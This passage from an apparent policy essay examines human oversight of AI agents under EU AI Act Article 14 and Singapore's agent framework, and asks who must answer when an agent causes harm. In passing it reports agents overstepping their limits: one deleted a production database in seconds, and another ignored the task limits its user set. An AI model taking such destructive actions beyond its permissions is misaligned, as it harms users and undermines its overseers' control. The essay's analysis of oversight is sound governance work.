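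However, the original provider does not have these duties if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many providers will presumably state this. The personnel department could then have a provider's obligations without any right to the information it needs to meet them.

### In advance or action by action?

An agent may take dozens of actions an hour, so it is unclear what "effective" oversight under Article 14 would involve. Baum and colleagues argue that a deployer may be able to provide it by writing an agenda of limits and priorities before the run, inspecting the record afterwards and revising the agenda. They reason that approving every action removes the benefit of using an agent, while checking only overall patterns reveals harm too late.

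They match their proposal to the abilities Article 14 requires of overseers. A readable record helps the overseer detect anomalies, and an agenda that states reasons as well as rules helps her interpret what the agent did. The power to revise the agenda, combined with automatic triggers and a stop control, lets her override or interrupt the agent. They want to keep runtime oversight but decide in advance when it is needed. The Act's preamble gives them some support, because the passage in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* calls for built-in constraints that the system can't override, and somebody has to set those before the run.

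Sirkkavaara (2026), *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a discussion forum run by the Commission, takes the opposite view. It argues that Article 14 has force for agents only at the level of the single action, because no test before release can cover every sequence of actions an agent might take. The post therefore proposes that a system permit each consequential action, deny it or refer it to a person, and record the reason in a tamper-evident log. The system should also show how uncertain its risk estimate is, since a score of 0.4 with a range of 0.15 to 0.85 calls for more caution than one with a range of 0.35 to 0.45. The post recommends an open-source tool built for this purpose, so it isn't a disinterested reading of the law.

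Sirkkavaara's example is an agent that may read, export and delete data. Each action looks harmless, but together they can amount to theft. Another forum member, Remy Wehrung, replied that somebody should first have to justify giving one agent all three permissions. Wehrung also pointed out that regulators don't supervise banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Sirkkavaara answered that banks do score every transaction automatically and refer a few to staff, and that design promises without runtime evidence are "governance-by-affidavit". The two eventually agreed that oversight needs both design promises and runtime evidence.

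The data-theft example is weaker support for action-by-action checks than it seems, because a check that judged each action alone would pass all three.

The wording of Article 14 also supports Baum and colleagues on approvals. People must be *able* to monitor, override and stop a system while it is in use, but the article doesn't generally require anyone to approve each action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification systems, where two people must normally confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers could have written a similar rule for every high-risk system if they had wanted one.

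Nobody can properly monitor an agent that leaves no record of its actions. The most plausible reading is that deployers will need records that show individual actions, but won't need a person to approve each one. This is still uncertain, because in May 2026 the Commission was still planning its compliance guidelines.

How regulators test for compliance could matter more than who is right about this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A permission prompt would do well on a checklist, because a person sees the action and can refuse it, but badly in an experiment like Anthropic's, in which testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Article 14 also mentions a stop button, but one would not have helped PocketOS, whose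 agent deleted the database in nine seconds.

### Singapore's voluntary approach

Singapore has so far relied on guidance. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Before launch, they should choose suitable tasks and limit the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. They should define the checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, and test and control the agent throughout its life. They should also tell end users what the agent can do and train them to use it responsibly. Unlike the EU's oversight duties, this guidance applies whether or not the agent's purpose is on a list. An organisation that followed it could have required a person to approve deletions on a shared server, which would have covered the branch case.

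The expert consensus that Singapore organised in May 2026 brings in more parties, including cloud platforms and open-source projects. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles, grouped by stage. Developers should start by limiting each agent's access, giving it a traceable identity and keeping records that others can audit. The next principles call for tests before deployment, including tests of how the agent resists attacks and behaves alongside other agents. The principles for operation cover monitoring, interruption, legible behaviour and human oversight. The experts admit that the evidence is much stronger for some principles than others, and that multi-agent systems are among the least settled areas.

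The consensus allows approval requirements to relax as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible if the evidence of reliability is good, and factories treat trusted suppliers similarly. A long run of approvals is poor evidence, because tired people approve dangerous actions too. An organisation would do better to check a random sample of finished work, relax the rules for one type of action at a time, and restart the process when the model changes. Even then, a clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters, so the organisation should relax checks on irreversible actions last.

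### Answerable without being at fault

Legal duties don't settle who owes an explanation when an agent causes harm although everyone followed the rules. Baum and colleagues argue that the person who set the agenda does, even if she wasn't at fault. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some roles carry a duty to guard other people against certain harms. A driver, for example, must guard against collisions.
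2. A person who delegates part of her role to an agent meets this duty by setting the agent's agenda, inspecting what it did and revising the agenda.
3. What she must answer for afterwards depends on what she had a duty to guard against beforehand, a principle they take from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff.
4. If a harm of that kind occurs, she therefore owes an answer to the people it affected, whether or not she could have foreseen the particular action that caused it.

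A person can be answerable in this sense without deserving blame. The head of the research group might justify herself by showing that her agenda was sound, or she might admit that it had a gap and offer an excuse, such as that she couldn't reasonably have known about it. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. The student whose meeting the agent declined is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent declined it.

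The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person can answer for a harm only if she had an opportunity, in that situation, to respond to the reasons against causing it. She had no such opportunity if the harm was unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply from their co-author Maximilian Kiener, that she is still answerable because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm.

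A flaw in training is a hard case for this reply. Suppose a user gives an agent a clear task and sensible limits, and the agent ignores them because its model's safety training, like Claude 4's, included almost no tool use. The user couldn't have known about the gap. Baum and colleagues would call this a compliance failure, for which the provider must answer. But they don't think responsibility is a fixed quantity, so the provider's share doesn't reduce the user's. Both could owe a full account, though the user's might be short, covering only the limits they set, the record, and why they couldn't have known about the flaw.

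It seems fair to ask for that account if the user had a precaution that would work whatever the cause. A user can keep a separate backup, or give an agent credentials that can't delete anything, without knowing about a gap in its training. The argument is weaker for Jason Lemkin's team at SaaStr, who didn't know about the shared database and had no way to enforce a freeze. Apart from keeping their own backup, they could have done little except not use the agent. Baum and colleagues count the decision whether to deploy as part of the duty. But if being able to not use an agent is opportunity enough, every user is answerable for almost any harm within their role, and the appeal to precautions adds very little.

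Their account also leaves open who should pay compensation. Most deployers under the EU Act will be institutions, but the account covers only a single person who supervises agents, and they say it would need further work before it applied to institutions.

### Users who lack the means

Mitchell and colleagues object that users must oversee agents without the means to do it. They find the same gap in governance frameworks, which list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone can realistically do it at each decision. Users also have a conflict of interest, because they want the task finished but are supposed to find reasons to stop it.

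Mitchell and colleagues want deploying organisations to choose overseers who have relevant expertise and don't benefit from approving the work, and to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The company that He and colleagues studied had a target of doubling its merged pull requests, so a reviewer who slowed down to read more carefully would have been working against it. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring authority, training and "necessary support" for overseers, but it doesn't mention time or incentives, and it protects only people who oversee high-risk systems.

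Baum and colleagues accept much of this. They say that oversight will fail in practice if it demands too much of an unsupported person, and that an employer's rules may dictate part of the agenda. In their view, the provider has its own duty to supply a system that people can oversee, and the deployer has a duty to assign someone competent. But they think a user who lacked support would still be obliged to answer, though with a good excuse.

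That distinction may not hold in a workplace, where the person who has to explain an accident often gets blamed for it. An employee who didn't choose the agent, set its permissions or decide how much time to allow for review had little of the earlier opportunity the argument depends on, while the employer and the provider had most of it.

Baum and colleagues do not specify the order in which answerable parties should explain themselves. One reasonable order would start with whoever could most easily have prevented the harm. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway would first have to explain why a program could delete a volume without the 48-hour delay that applied on its website. After that, Jeremy Crane would have to explain why a powerful token was in a file the agent could read. Anthropic would also have to explain what it had done about a tendency it had already described in its system card.
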